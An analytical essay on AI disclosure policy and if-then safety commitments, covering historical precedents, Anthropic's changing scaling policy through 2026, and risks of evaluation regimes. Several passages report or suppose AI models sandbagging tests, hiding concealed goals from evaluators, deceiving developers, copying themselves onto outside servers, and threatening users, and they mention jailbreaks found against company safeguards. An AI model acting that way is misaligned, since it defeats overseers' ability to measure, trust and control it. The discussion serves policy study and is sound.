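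The FDA could have moved to take Vioxx off the market, but Merck withdrew it first. Merck later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits over the drug. Courts therefore had power to act too, although only after the harm. The prospect of such lawsuits also gives any drug company a reason to act on bad news.

### How disclosure can create levers

Merck's case suggests a reply to the objection. Publication informs many people who have some power over a company, so legislators do not have to create every power to act in advance. If regulators, customers and courts each had an independent 30% chance of acting on a report, the chance that at least one would act would be about 66% (1 − 0.7³). The true figure would probably be lower, since all of them may fail to understand the same report.

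Sometimes the recipient of information can act on it without having power over anyone else. In 2022 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency began warning organisations about weaknesses in their own computer systems. According to Gailmard and colleagues, it notified more than 7,600 organisations, which dealt with over 3 million vulnerabilities as a result. These organisations controlled the systems and had good reason to protect them. An AI company that learns of a flaw in its product may be in the same position, but one that learns its best model is dangerous has to give something up to act on that information.

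The Toxics Release Inventory is a harder test, because companies had to publish facts that embarrassed them. In 1986, after a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, had killed more than 2,000 people, Congress required American manufacturers to report each year how many pounds of each toxic chemical every factory released. The law required only reporting, yet manufacturers promised drastic cuts nearly a year before the first figures came out, and reported releases fell substantially over the next decade.

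Fung and colleagues looked for whoever had caused this. The share prices of many heavy polluters fell after the first figures came out, but there was little sign of lasting pressure from the market. House prices did not appear to respond, and few local campaigns against polluters formed. The keenest users of the data were members of Congress and federal regulators, who had wanted stricter rules for more than a decade but had lacked reliable data to support them. Disclosure helped them get those rules.

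The pollution figures also show that measuring success by what companies report can be misleading. Some of the decline came from new ways of estimating releases, and some companies replaced listed chemicals with others that were not necessarily less toxic. It is still unclear whether public health improved.

Mortgage disclosure in the United States combines public pressure with regulators' power over bank mergers. A 1975 law, which Congress strengthened in 1989, requires banks to publish data on who receives their mortgage loans. Community groups used the data to shame banks that neglected poor and minority districts. Regulators also consider the data when a bank asks permission to merge, and researchers found that banks tended to improve their lending before they applied. Shame alone might have had some effect, but a bank that wants to merge has a much stronger reason to change its lending.

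Reports may also persuade lawmakers to create missing powers. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that reports let policymakers add regulation only where there are gaps. In 1938, for example, Congress first required manufacturers to provide evidence that their drugs were safe, after more than 100 people had died from an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide.

### The Los Angeles restaurant grades

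The best-known evidence that customers can supply the power to act on information comes from Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Restaurants received an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79.

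In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie compared inspections and restaurant revenue before and after hygiene grades appeared in restaurant windows. Inspectors had already visited for years, and the county could close a restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row or had a severe problem such as an infestation. Yet before the grades were displayed, a restaurant's hygiene score had no measurable effect on its revenue. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and 0.7% at B-grade ones, and fell by about 1% at C-grade ones. Compulsory display also raised inspection scores by 5.3% on average.

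Jin and Leslie used hospital admissions to rule out the possibility that inspectors had only become more generous once a bad grade could hurt a business. They compared the change in admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California, and used other digestive disorders as a further check. The grades appeared to have cut admissions for foodborne illness by about 20%.

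That result has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California shortly before the period Jin and Leslie studied. Much of the apparent benefit came from the outbreak dying down. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading policy, they found the same apparent effect.

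In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but agreed that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have had benefits outside the county. The critics answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding two earlier years of data removed any evidence of an effect on hospital admissions, and that such spillovers would undermine the original comparison. The critics seem to have the stronger case, since spillovers do not explain why the decline began before the grades existed.

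Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so there is still good evidence that customers responded to the grades and that restaurants scored better. But the hospital data were the main reason to believe that the kitchens had become cleaner. Without them, lenient inspectors could again explain some of the improvement in scores. The high rating that Fung and colleagues gave to restaurant grading relied on the same hospital result, so it is doubtful that the most celebrated success of disclosure made people safer.

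Los Angeles also had advantages that AI policy lacks. The county went from a television exposé to a new law in a month partly because it already had inspectors, a scoring system and records for every restaurant. Diners could see the grade at the door and go elsewhere. Customers of an AI company can switch to a competitor if they dislike what they read about its products, but this gives them much less influence over an unreleased model that the company is using for its own research. Investors may even encourage the company rather than restrain it. If they learned that an unreleased model had made its research fifty times faster, many would want to buy more shares.

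## The view that responses should be fixed in advance

A regulator with the power to act on a report may still delay, and a company that learns something alarming about its best model has commercial reasons to wait. One proposed remedy is an if-then commitment, a promise made before the information arrives to respond in a set way if a specified condition, called the trigger, is met. If the promise is kept, a test result that meets the trigger leads to action without a new debate about what to do.

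### Karnofsky's proposal

The best-known account is *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. An if-then commitment requires risk mitigations Y to be in place if an AI model has capability X, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to implement them.

In Karnofsky's one detailed example, the trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model that can coach a malicious person through producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person would have a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and he suggests that a chance of success above 10% might count. A developer with such a model could offer it only where determined users would reliably fail to get this help, and would have to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain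 them. A developer that could not meet both conditions should not deploy or keep the model.

Nobody can test a model by having novices build real weapons with its help. Researchers can set novices laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive, so most tests ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering these is much easier than guiding a novice to success, so a model that does well isn't necessarily dangerous, though one that does badly is probably safe. Karnofsky suggests that developers leave a buffer by acting when tests show that a model is near the tripwire, rather than waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

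He presents the commitment as a compromise between people who expect the capability soon and people who doubt it will ever come. The first group expects the commitment to produce important safeguards, and the second expects to pay for little beyond testing. Let *p* be the probability that a model reaches the trigger, *B* the harm that the safeguards would then prevent, *C* their cost and *t* the cost of testing. Ignoring false alarms, the commitment is worth *p*(*B* − *C*) − *t*. If *B* − *C* is 100 and *t* is 1, the commitment is worth 89 to someone who puts *p* at 90% and 1 to someone who puts it at 2%, so both would agree to it.

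They do have to agree that *B* exceeds *C*, meaning that the response would be right if the trigger occurred. Agreeing on this is easy for safeguards against weapons advice but much harder for a promise to halt research once AI has begun to speed it up. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions of this kind concentrate power, so they might refuse to sign even if they expected the trigger never to occur.

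Karnofsky concedes that voluntary promises are unlikely to stop companies racing for large commercial opportunities, and that developers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. Noticing and reacting may work better than advance commitments for harms that build up through many small incidents. If dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years, the commitments may not be ready. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, although he argues that AI developers should face stricter rules than they would set for themselves.

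### How London plans for a rising sea

Flood planners have used conditional plans for longer. They work out the conditions under which each defence would stop being adequate, then choose signposts (what to monitor) and triggers (the values at which the next decision is due). Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues set out a well-known version in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), whose pathways are the different sequences of measures a plan could follow as conditions change.

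The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, used this approach for London in its Thames Estuary 2100 plan of 2012. It planned for the sea to rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100 but kept open options that could cope with 2.7 metres. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, storm surges, river flow, the condition of the defences and building on the flood plain. It reviews them every five years and the whole plan every ten. Another indicator is how often the Thames Barrier closes, which the agency wants to keep to about 50 times a year because engineers need time between closures to maintain the gates. The barrier closed 50 times in the stormy winter of 2013–14, but one winter is not enough to show that the long-run average has risen.

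Under the plan, the agency intends to choose a long-term successor to the present system by 2040, which leaves three decades to build it and have it working by 2070. These dates can change, and in 2023 the agency brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upriver of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

If a defence becomes inadequate once the sea has risen by *H*, the sea rises by *r* a year and a replacement takes *L* years, the decision to replace it is due when the rise reaches *H* − *rL*. For a defence that can cope with a rise of 100 centimetres and takes 30 years to replace, the decision is due at 70 centimetres if the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, and at 40 if it rises by 2.

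AI developers have far less time. According to METR's figures, the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubled roughly every three months between March 2024 and February 2026. If that pace continued and a safeguard took a year to build, a developer would have to start building it when models could handle tasks only about a fifteenth as long as the dangerous ones.

London's planners also have an indicator that is easy to measure, and no rival city gains by delaying its own flood walls. They have committed to less than Karnofsky's example would, since his would fix both the trigger and the response. When London reaches a trigger, the Environment Agency must make a decision, but it can still choose between higher walls and a new barrier.

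### What became of Anthropic's promises

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and each level applied to models above a given capability. If a model needed safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would pause deployment or development until they were. It left the highest levels largely undefined, hoping to define them as models improved.

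The policy had its clearest success in May 2025, when Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, mainly to prevent people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop better classifiers, systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. But in the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that only a few employees could steal a model.

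| Commitment | What happened | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons | Kept, from May 2025 | It could no longer show that the risk was low |
| Stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and adapt | Dropped in October 2024 and replaced by further testing | The abilities it had first described did not justify ASL-3 |
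| Full tests every three months | Changed to six months in October 2024, after one round of tests was three days late | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests |
| Tests for the next safety level ready before models reached the current one | Dropped in March 2025 | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| No training or deployment without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors do | Replaced in February 2026 | One company cannot contain the risk by stopping alone |

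The last change is by far the most important. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether models had crossed a threshold, so crossing one did little to persuade other companies or governments. The political climate had turned against regulation. The highest safety levels might also require protection that no company could achieve alone. For instance, a RAND report had found that stopping the most skilled state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined those levels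 to be easy to meet, but it said this would defeat their purpose.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still commits to delaying AI development in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. It also remains free to pause at any time.

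GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* judged that honesty about such constraints was better than retaining promises the company would not honor, but raised the concern that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. The revision still shows that the original commitment did not bind Anthropic once it would have become hard to keep.

### The trigger of November 2026

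The threshold for automated research soon tested the new policy. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It would also be met if Anthropic observed or expected AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, and on course to accelerate further. In the policy's example, better algorithms and more computing power would normally produce a ninefold gain over a given period. Doubling the rate would fit two periods of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9²).

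In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

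On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

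Under the policy, Anthropic should now carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development, test its models systematically for dangerous goals and publish its findings for outside review. It had already done some of this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October it finished building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. But the trigger requires Anthropic to stop training only if one of the two conditions about competitors holds. Anthropic's pause in the general release of new advanced models at the end of November was voluntary (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

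IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an earlier version of the prospectus in which Anthropic said it was considering further changes to the policy to keep humans in charge of developing frontier models. Those changes would strengthen the policy, which suggests that a company free to revise a commitment does not always weaken it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

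OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in draft in December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or below. A revision in April 2025 kept only the high and critical levels and dropped persuasion from the main areas of risk. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, as high-risk for biological and chemical weapons. Like Anthropic two months earlier, it introduced the matching safeguards without definitive evidence that the system had crossed the threshold.

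Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, listed dangerous capability levels but left the company to choose its responses case by case. Karnofsky noted that the company intended to match responses to levels later, and in February 2025 it recommended a level of security for each capability level. That August, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model for difficult reasoning, had reached its early-warning level for help with weapons of mass destruction.

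All three companies responded to warnings about biological weapons, mostly by blocking certain requests. Anthropic says it introduced its safeguards at reasonable cost. None of these cases shows that a company would keep a promise to stop developing AI while its competitors continued.

### Where the promises are weak

Vague triggers matter most when a company has a lot to lose by responding. A company that is unsure whether its model could help make a weapon can block weapons questions as a precaution. If the response is to halt research, every doubt about the measurement becomes a reason to continue. More testing does not always remove the doubt. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic also revised its definition of automated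 research in April and July 2026. Each change had a sensible reason, but a threshold that keeps changing does little to prevent arguments about whether a company has reached it.

Anthropic also judges its own risk assessments. Under version 3.4, its chief executive and another senior member of staff make the final decision on whether an assessment is adequate. Outside review is compulsory if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information. A trust that oversees the company must approve the reviewers. These rules are improvements, and METR was able to publish its disagreement in November, but reviewers can only comment. Readers may also be unable to check the reviewers' reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had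 found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

Competitors who have made no promise are the hardest problem. Karnofsky suggests an escape clause, which would release a company from its commitments if a developer that ignores them is close to building a more capable model. This would keep careful companies in the race, but the clause would apply exactly when competition is most dangerous. Anthropic's current promises to delay have a similar weakness. They require clear or strong evidence about competitors' unreleased models, which competitors have good reason to hide. If Anthropic is unsure whether a competitor is close behind, neither promise applies.

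A trigger may also be set for the wrong danger. Anthropic came to think that its early trigger for models that could copy themselves was too sensitive. The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes the opposite complaint. It lists commitments people might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI appeared to deceive its developers or pretended to share their goals, and argues that models have since done or nearly done everything on the list without causing a pause. Nobody made these commitments, but the thought experiment suggests that people get used to a danger as it approaches, which is a good reason to write commitments early. Karnofsky argues that some responses are useful even when the trigger is wrong. Strong security for model weights, for example, would help against many dangers, including some that nobody has thought of.

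### Responses that need several actors

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that these frameworks have a deeper limitation, because each covers only what one company will do. Suppose a model copies itself onto outside servers but cannot improve itself further. Its developer can shut down the original, but stopping the copy may require a cloud provider to cut off the servers, power or telephone network operators to isolate their systems, and a government agency to coordinate them. If none of them knows what would lead the others to act, they will first discuss this seriously during the emergency.

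Mengesha cites climate experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avert a shared catastrophe. When the players did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate. AI companies with different ideas of what counts as dangerous may have the same difficulty cooperating.

The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and run exercises. Participants might have to post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when the conditions in their own plan were met, while those with good plans might get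 access to public computing resources or government contracts. Public health and nuclear safety already have parts of such a system. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents.

The registry is itself an information policy, but it would collect information about what people intend to do rather than what AI can do. That could help even without penalties, since a cloud provider could prepare if it learned that an AI company was counting on it. Mengesha admits that organisations might file impressive plans they can't or don't intend to carry out, and that a tidy set of plans could create false confidence. Regular exercises would expose some of these empty plans. The bonds would be a stronger test, but companies are unlikely to risk much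 money unless a law requires it.

### When the promise is a law

A law can bind competitors that would never volunteer, and a company cannot rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but companies still choose their own triggers and responses. A law could instead set both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei leads Anthropic, so the company would then be asking the state to impose a restraint that it says it cannot adopt alone.

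American banking law has contained a rule of this kind since 1991. Regulators must place tighter restrictions on a bank as its capital falls. Once its tangible equity drops to 2% of its assets, they generally have 90 days to put it into receivership. Congress wanted to stop regulators from leaving failing banks open in the hope that they would recover, as many regulators had done in the 1980s at great public expense. The rule made waiting harder, but the US Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that it had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund after the financial crisis. Capital is a lagging indicator, often falling long after a bank's loans have gone bad.

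In its prospectus, Anthropic described much of its own evidence on AI progress in the same way. To deal with the delay, its policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. That is sensible for a company that wants to act early, but it would be hard to enforce against one that does not. A court would find it much harder to prove that a company secretly expected its next model to double the pace of research than to check a bank's capital ratio.

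Legal triggers are also slower to correct. Anthropic changed its definition of automated research twice in less than four months, and few legislatures could act that quickly. Lawmakers could let an agency adjust the trigger, but the agency could then weaken it or delay using it, and a fixed response was meant to remove that discretion. A national law would not cover developers abroad, so a company facing a compulsory halt could still argue that foreign competitors would overtake it.

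## The view that information policies can do harm in some scenarios

Other critics think an information policy can leave the world worse off, whereas the objections so far imply at worst a waste of time and money. Some fear that governments will study AI when they should be restraining it. Others fear side effects, such as a disclosure that helps a rival or a clean test result that makes people careless. If either group is right about even one scenario, the policies may not be robust.

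### Calls for evidence as a means of delay

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before acting can make evidence harder to get. It responds to politicians, investors and academics who wanted proof of harm before any far-reaching AI rules. In 2024, for example, several members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047 partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

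Threatened industries have used the same demand to delay action. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, yet a year later a cancer doctor urged Congress to take no action without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990 Fred Singer, a physicist who opposed action on climate change, called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues print both remarks beside a passage from the 2024 letter on AI and invite readers to guess which is which. They also cite S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of denial. He later wrote that demanding scientific proof always leads to inaction and delay.

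The comparison has limits. Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while some leading figures in AI talk openly about the risks of theirs. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) offers the cynical explanation that a company may stress the danger to persuade regulators that only that company can manage it. The tobacco industry was also resisting existing evidence. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so someone who asks for evidence that one could happen is not necessarily stalling.

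Casper and colleagues also doubt that the existing evidence is a fair sample. Companies choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers tend to study what they can easily measure, such as openly prejudiced statements, and neglect subtler bias in a model's associations. A long run without accidents can look like proof of safety, as it did to engineers before the space shuttle Challenger broke up on its tenth flight. Many researchers also have ties to the industry. A 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had company affiliations that it did not disclose.

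If companies were flooding regulators with slanted research, it should show up in their formal submissions. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in submissions of the same length, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, but the study does not cover private lobbying or findings that companies never released, where selective disclosure would have most of its effect.

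Casper and colleagues base their proposed remedy on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how developers go about their work. Ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly because they produce the missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process rules, including registration of large models, independent risk assessments, records of computing use and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of these goals and the United States met one.

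The best-known warning against waiting for evidence, by Casper and colleagues, ends by recommending information policies, much as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* did a few months later. But they also concede that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules, which leaves room for some of the delay they fear.

### The case for restricting AI before the evidence arrives

People who want a halt now do not accept that concession. Many of them work at or with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance research argues that developers will soon build systems that outperform the best humans at any task, with no reliable way to control them, and that the default result is probably human extinction. It adds that a disaster might come without warning and that models may deliberately do badly on tests of their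 abilities.

On these premises, a government that decides to learn first is betting on a slow scenario. Suppose that a needless halt in a slow world costs *C*, that failing to halt in a fast one costs *L*, and that any warning comes too late to help. If *p* is the probability of a rapid takeoff, learning first is the better choice only if

*pL* < (1 − *p*)*C*.

If *L* is a hundred times *C*, then *p* has to be below about 1%. Someone could reject this calculation by doubting that a halt would work, or by arguing, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that nobody can estimate these quantities.

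The AI Futures Project compares the choice to early March 2020, when some commentators treated a COVID-19 pandemic as too speculative to worry about because nobody had shown that the virus would spread elsewhere as it had in Wuhan. In its view, people who are very uncertain about a danger often act as if they were sure they were safe. It concedes that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, proved unfounded.

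Learning first also depends on people responding to the evidence once it appears. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* examines whether a smaller disaster might prompt governments to act before a larger one. The disaster would have to come early enough, surprise people, be clearly the work of AI and turn people against further AI development. An engineered pandemic might not meet several of these conditions. COVID-19 killed between 15 and 35 million people, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. Its origin is still disputed, which suggests that investigators might never discover that AI had helped someone design a later virus. If they did, governments might respond by using more AI to develop vaccines. Cyberattacks could worsen so gradually that people would get used to them.

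This is a good argument against waiting for a disaster, but a weaker one against routine disclosure. People might mistake a disaster involving AI for a natural outbreak, but that problem doesn't arise with a developer's quarterly figures on automated research. The figures might still arrive too late or mean little to their readers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have very little empirical understanding of how far AI could accelerate its own development, which is what a government would most need to know.

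A halt would require a great deal of information. If governments will not agree to one yet, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development if they decide to. This includes monitoring advanced chips and verifying that no country is cheating. The AI Futures Project, which called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026), also supports transparency. But The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, regards model evaluations and graded regulation as distractions from a global shutdown.

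There is little evidence on whether reporting laws distract lawmakers from stronger measures. California's transparency law came a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, so it did not cause that bill's defeat, though it may have reduced the pressure to revive it. Casper and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that information from process rules could persuade lawmakers to adopt stronger measures.

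### Costs, rivals and attackers

Compliance costs matter most if AI is a normal technology, because the concentration of power in a few firms is then among the most serious risks. If preparing reports costs every developer $1 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.01% of it on reports, while a company with revenue of $10 million spends 10%. The real costs are unclear. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, expect most of the expense to come from setting up a reporting system, but do not estimate the amount. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to carry out the most burdensome measures, such as risk assessments. Those promises suggest that large companies can afford the measures, but not that small ones can.

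The usual solution is a size threshold that exempts developers below a certain level of spending or computing power, but such thresholds are a poor guide to danger. Casper and colleagues defend them for process rules, arguing that a badly placed threshold at worst makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork. They overlook that it can also exempt developers who should be covered. In the UK government's Open Frontier scenario, where misuse is common, exempt developers could be responsible for much of the harm.

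Disclosures that help rivals are most dangerous in a rapid takeoff. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to models used internally, its competitors may conclude that automated research is working and rush to do the same. In a slow scenario, the same disclosure might only make the market more competitive. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment suggest that companies take the risk seriously, but they do not show how much the information would have sped up a competitor. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies publish summary figures, release some details after a short delay, and show the most sensitive ones only to regulators or to outside experts who have signed confidentiality agreements.

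The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* argues that much greater openness would weaken the race. If every company had to share its discoveries immediately, none could gain a lasting advantage by making them first. A company would then have less reason to develop a model whose reasoning people cannot read, since competitors could copy any advantage this brought. But the plan would make nearly all frontier AI research public and is part of a proposed agreement between the United States and China to limit the pace of AI. An ordinary disclosure law would require less sharing, so it could increase the pressure to race without removing the reward for winning.

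Detailed reports could also help attackers, particularly in Open Frontier. Outsiders who examine a company's defences closely find weaknesses in them. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers, working with non-public versions of safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI, found jailbreaks that worked on a wide range of requests. The companies used the results to strengthen their defences, but a criminal with the same access could have exploited the weaknesses.

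Most of this danger is avoidable. A company can explain publicly how it trains a model to behave well without revealing much that an attacker could use. It can give the details of its filters and monitors only to people it trusts. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) propose a clearinghouse that would receive reports of dangerous capabilities from developers and others, and pass the important ones to people who could prepare a defence.

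### Tests that companies avoid and tests that reassure

A duty to disclose bad results gives a developer a reason not to look for them. Suppose a test costs the developer 1 unit, has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, and saves 10 if it finds one. The test is worth running, because its expected value is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. If publishing the flaw would cost the developer 8 in lawsuits and lost customers, the expected value falls to 0.2 × (10 − 8) − 1 = −0.6, and the developer does better not to run the test. If confidential reporting or legal protection cuts that cost to 2, the expected value rises to 0.6 and the test is worth running.

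Lawyers have long given similar advice about written records. Casper and colleagues quote guidance warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw could later help an opponent in court. They found no case of an AI developer skipping a test for this reason, but such a decision would leave little trace. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, which supports disclosure, lists "safety theater" among the drawbacks of its own proposal, because companies that can't hide embarrassing results might avoid the research that produces them.

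The incentive to avoid testing exists in every scenario, but it would do the most harm in Take-Off, where a neglected test might have been the only chance to detect a system's concealed goals. A law can weaken this incentive by requiring companies to run tests as well as disclose what they find. Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare a company's safety records with those of its peers, so that having few records would become a liability. Protecting employees who report problems would make it harder for a company to ignore its engineers' suspicions.

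Clean test results can also do harm. *Shifting the burden of proof* criticises the practice of assuming that a model is safe if evaluators cannot show that it is dangerous. Suppose officials think a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and a test detects 60% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. A clean result should reduce their estimate to about 15%. But if dangerous models can recognise the test and hide their abilities, and it detects only 10% of them, the estimate should fall only to about 28%. Officials who overestimated the detection rate would become less cautious after learning almost nothing.

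The way developers use tests can make this worse. The blogger nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models describes running the same evaluations on many versions during training and using the results to guide further training. If a developer continues until a version passes, the released model will pass whether or not the developer has fixed the underlying problem.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that evaluations are harmful because they move the burden of proof away from AI companies. A reply posted below it points out that in common-law countries the burden already lies with whoever wants a new regulation. The reply seems right about the law, but an evaluation that finds no problems can still make that burden harder to meet. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, recalls a different approach, in which scientists preparing the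 first nuclear test calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and went ahead only after concluding that this was extraordinarily unlikely.

Evaluators can reduce false reassurance by keeping some tests out of training and stating what their tests could miss. Governments can require developers to make a positive case for safety. These measures help least in Take-Off, because a system with concealed goals may behave well on any test it recognises.

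### Public or confidential reporting

Confidential reporting helps with several of these problems, but it also has a drawback. The best-known case against relying on it comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, in an interview Rob Wiblin recorded for 80,000 Hours in October 2025. She wanted AI companies to publish measures of how much AI was speeding up their own research, along with their most worrying safety incidents.

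Cotra's argument is partly about expertise. Nobody yet knows exactly which figures would show that an intelligence explosion had begun, and she expects the answer to change as researchers learn more. A government office with 10 or even 50 staff would struggle to interpret the figures quickly, and might not be confident enough to raise the alarm. If the figures were public, researchers everywhere could analyse them and correct one another.

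Cotra also thinks that an alarm has to be public to have any effect. She compares this to Joe Biden's poor debate performance in 2024, which led to weeks of public argument and eventually to his withdrawal from the presidential race. A small group of officials would have found it very hard to bring that about alone. Public data could also change the minds of respected sceptics. She imagines Narayanan examining the data and announcing that the danger was real, which would persuade people who dismiss such warnings from the usual sources. Rumours from AI companies already circulate in San Francisco, but officials in Washington or London can't use them to justify decisions with serious downsides.

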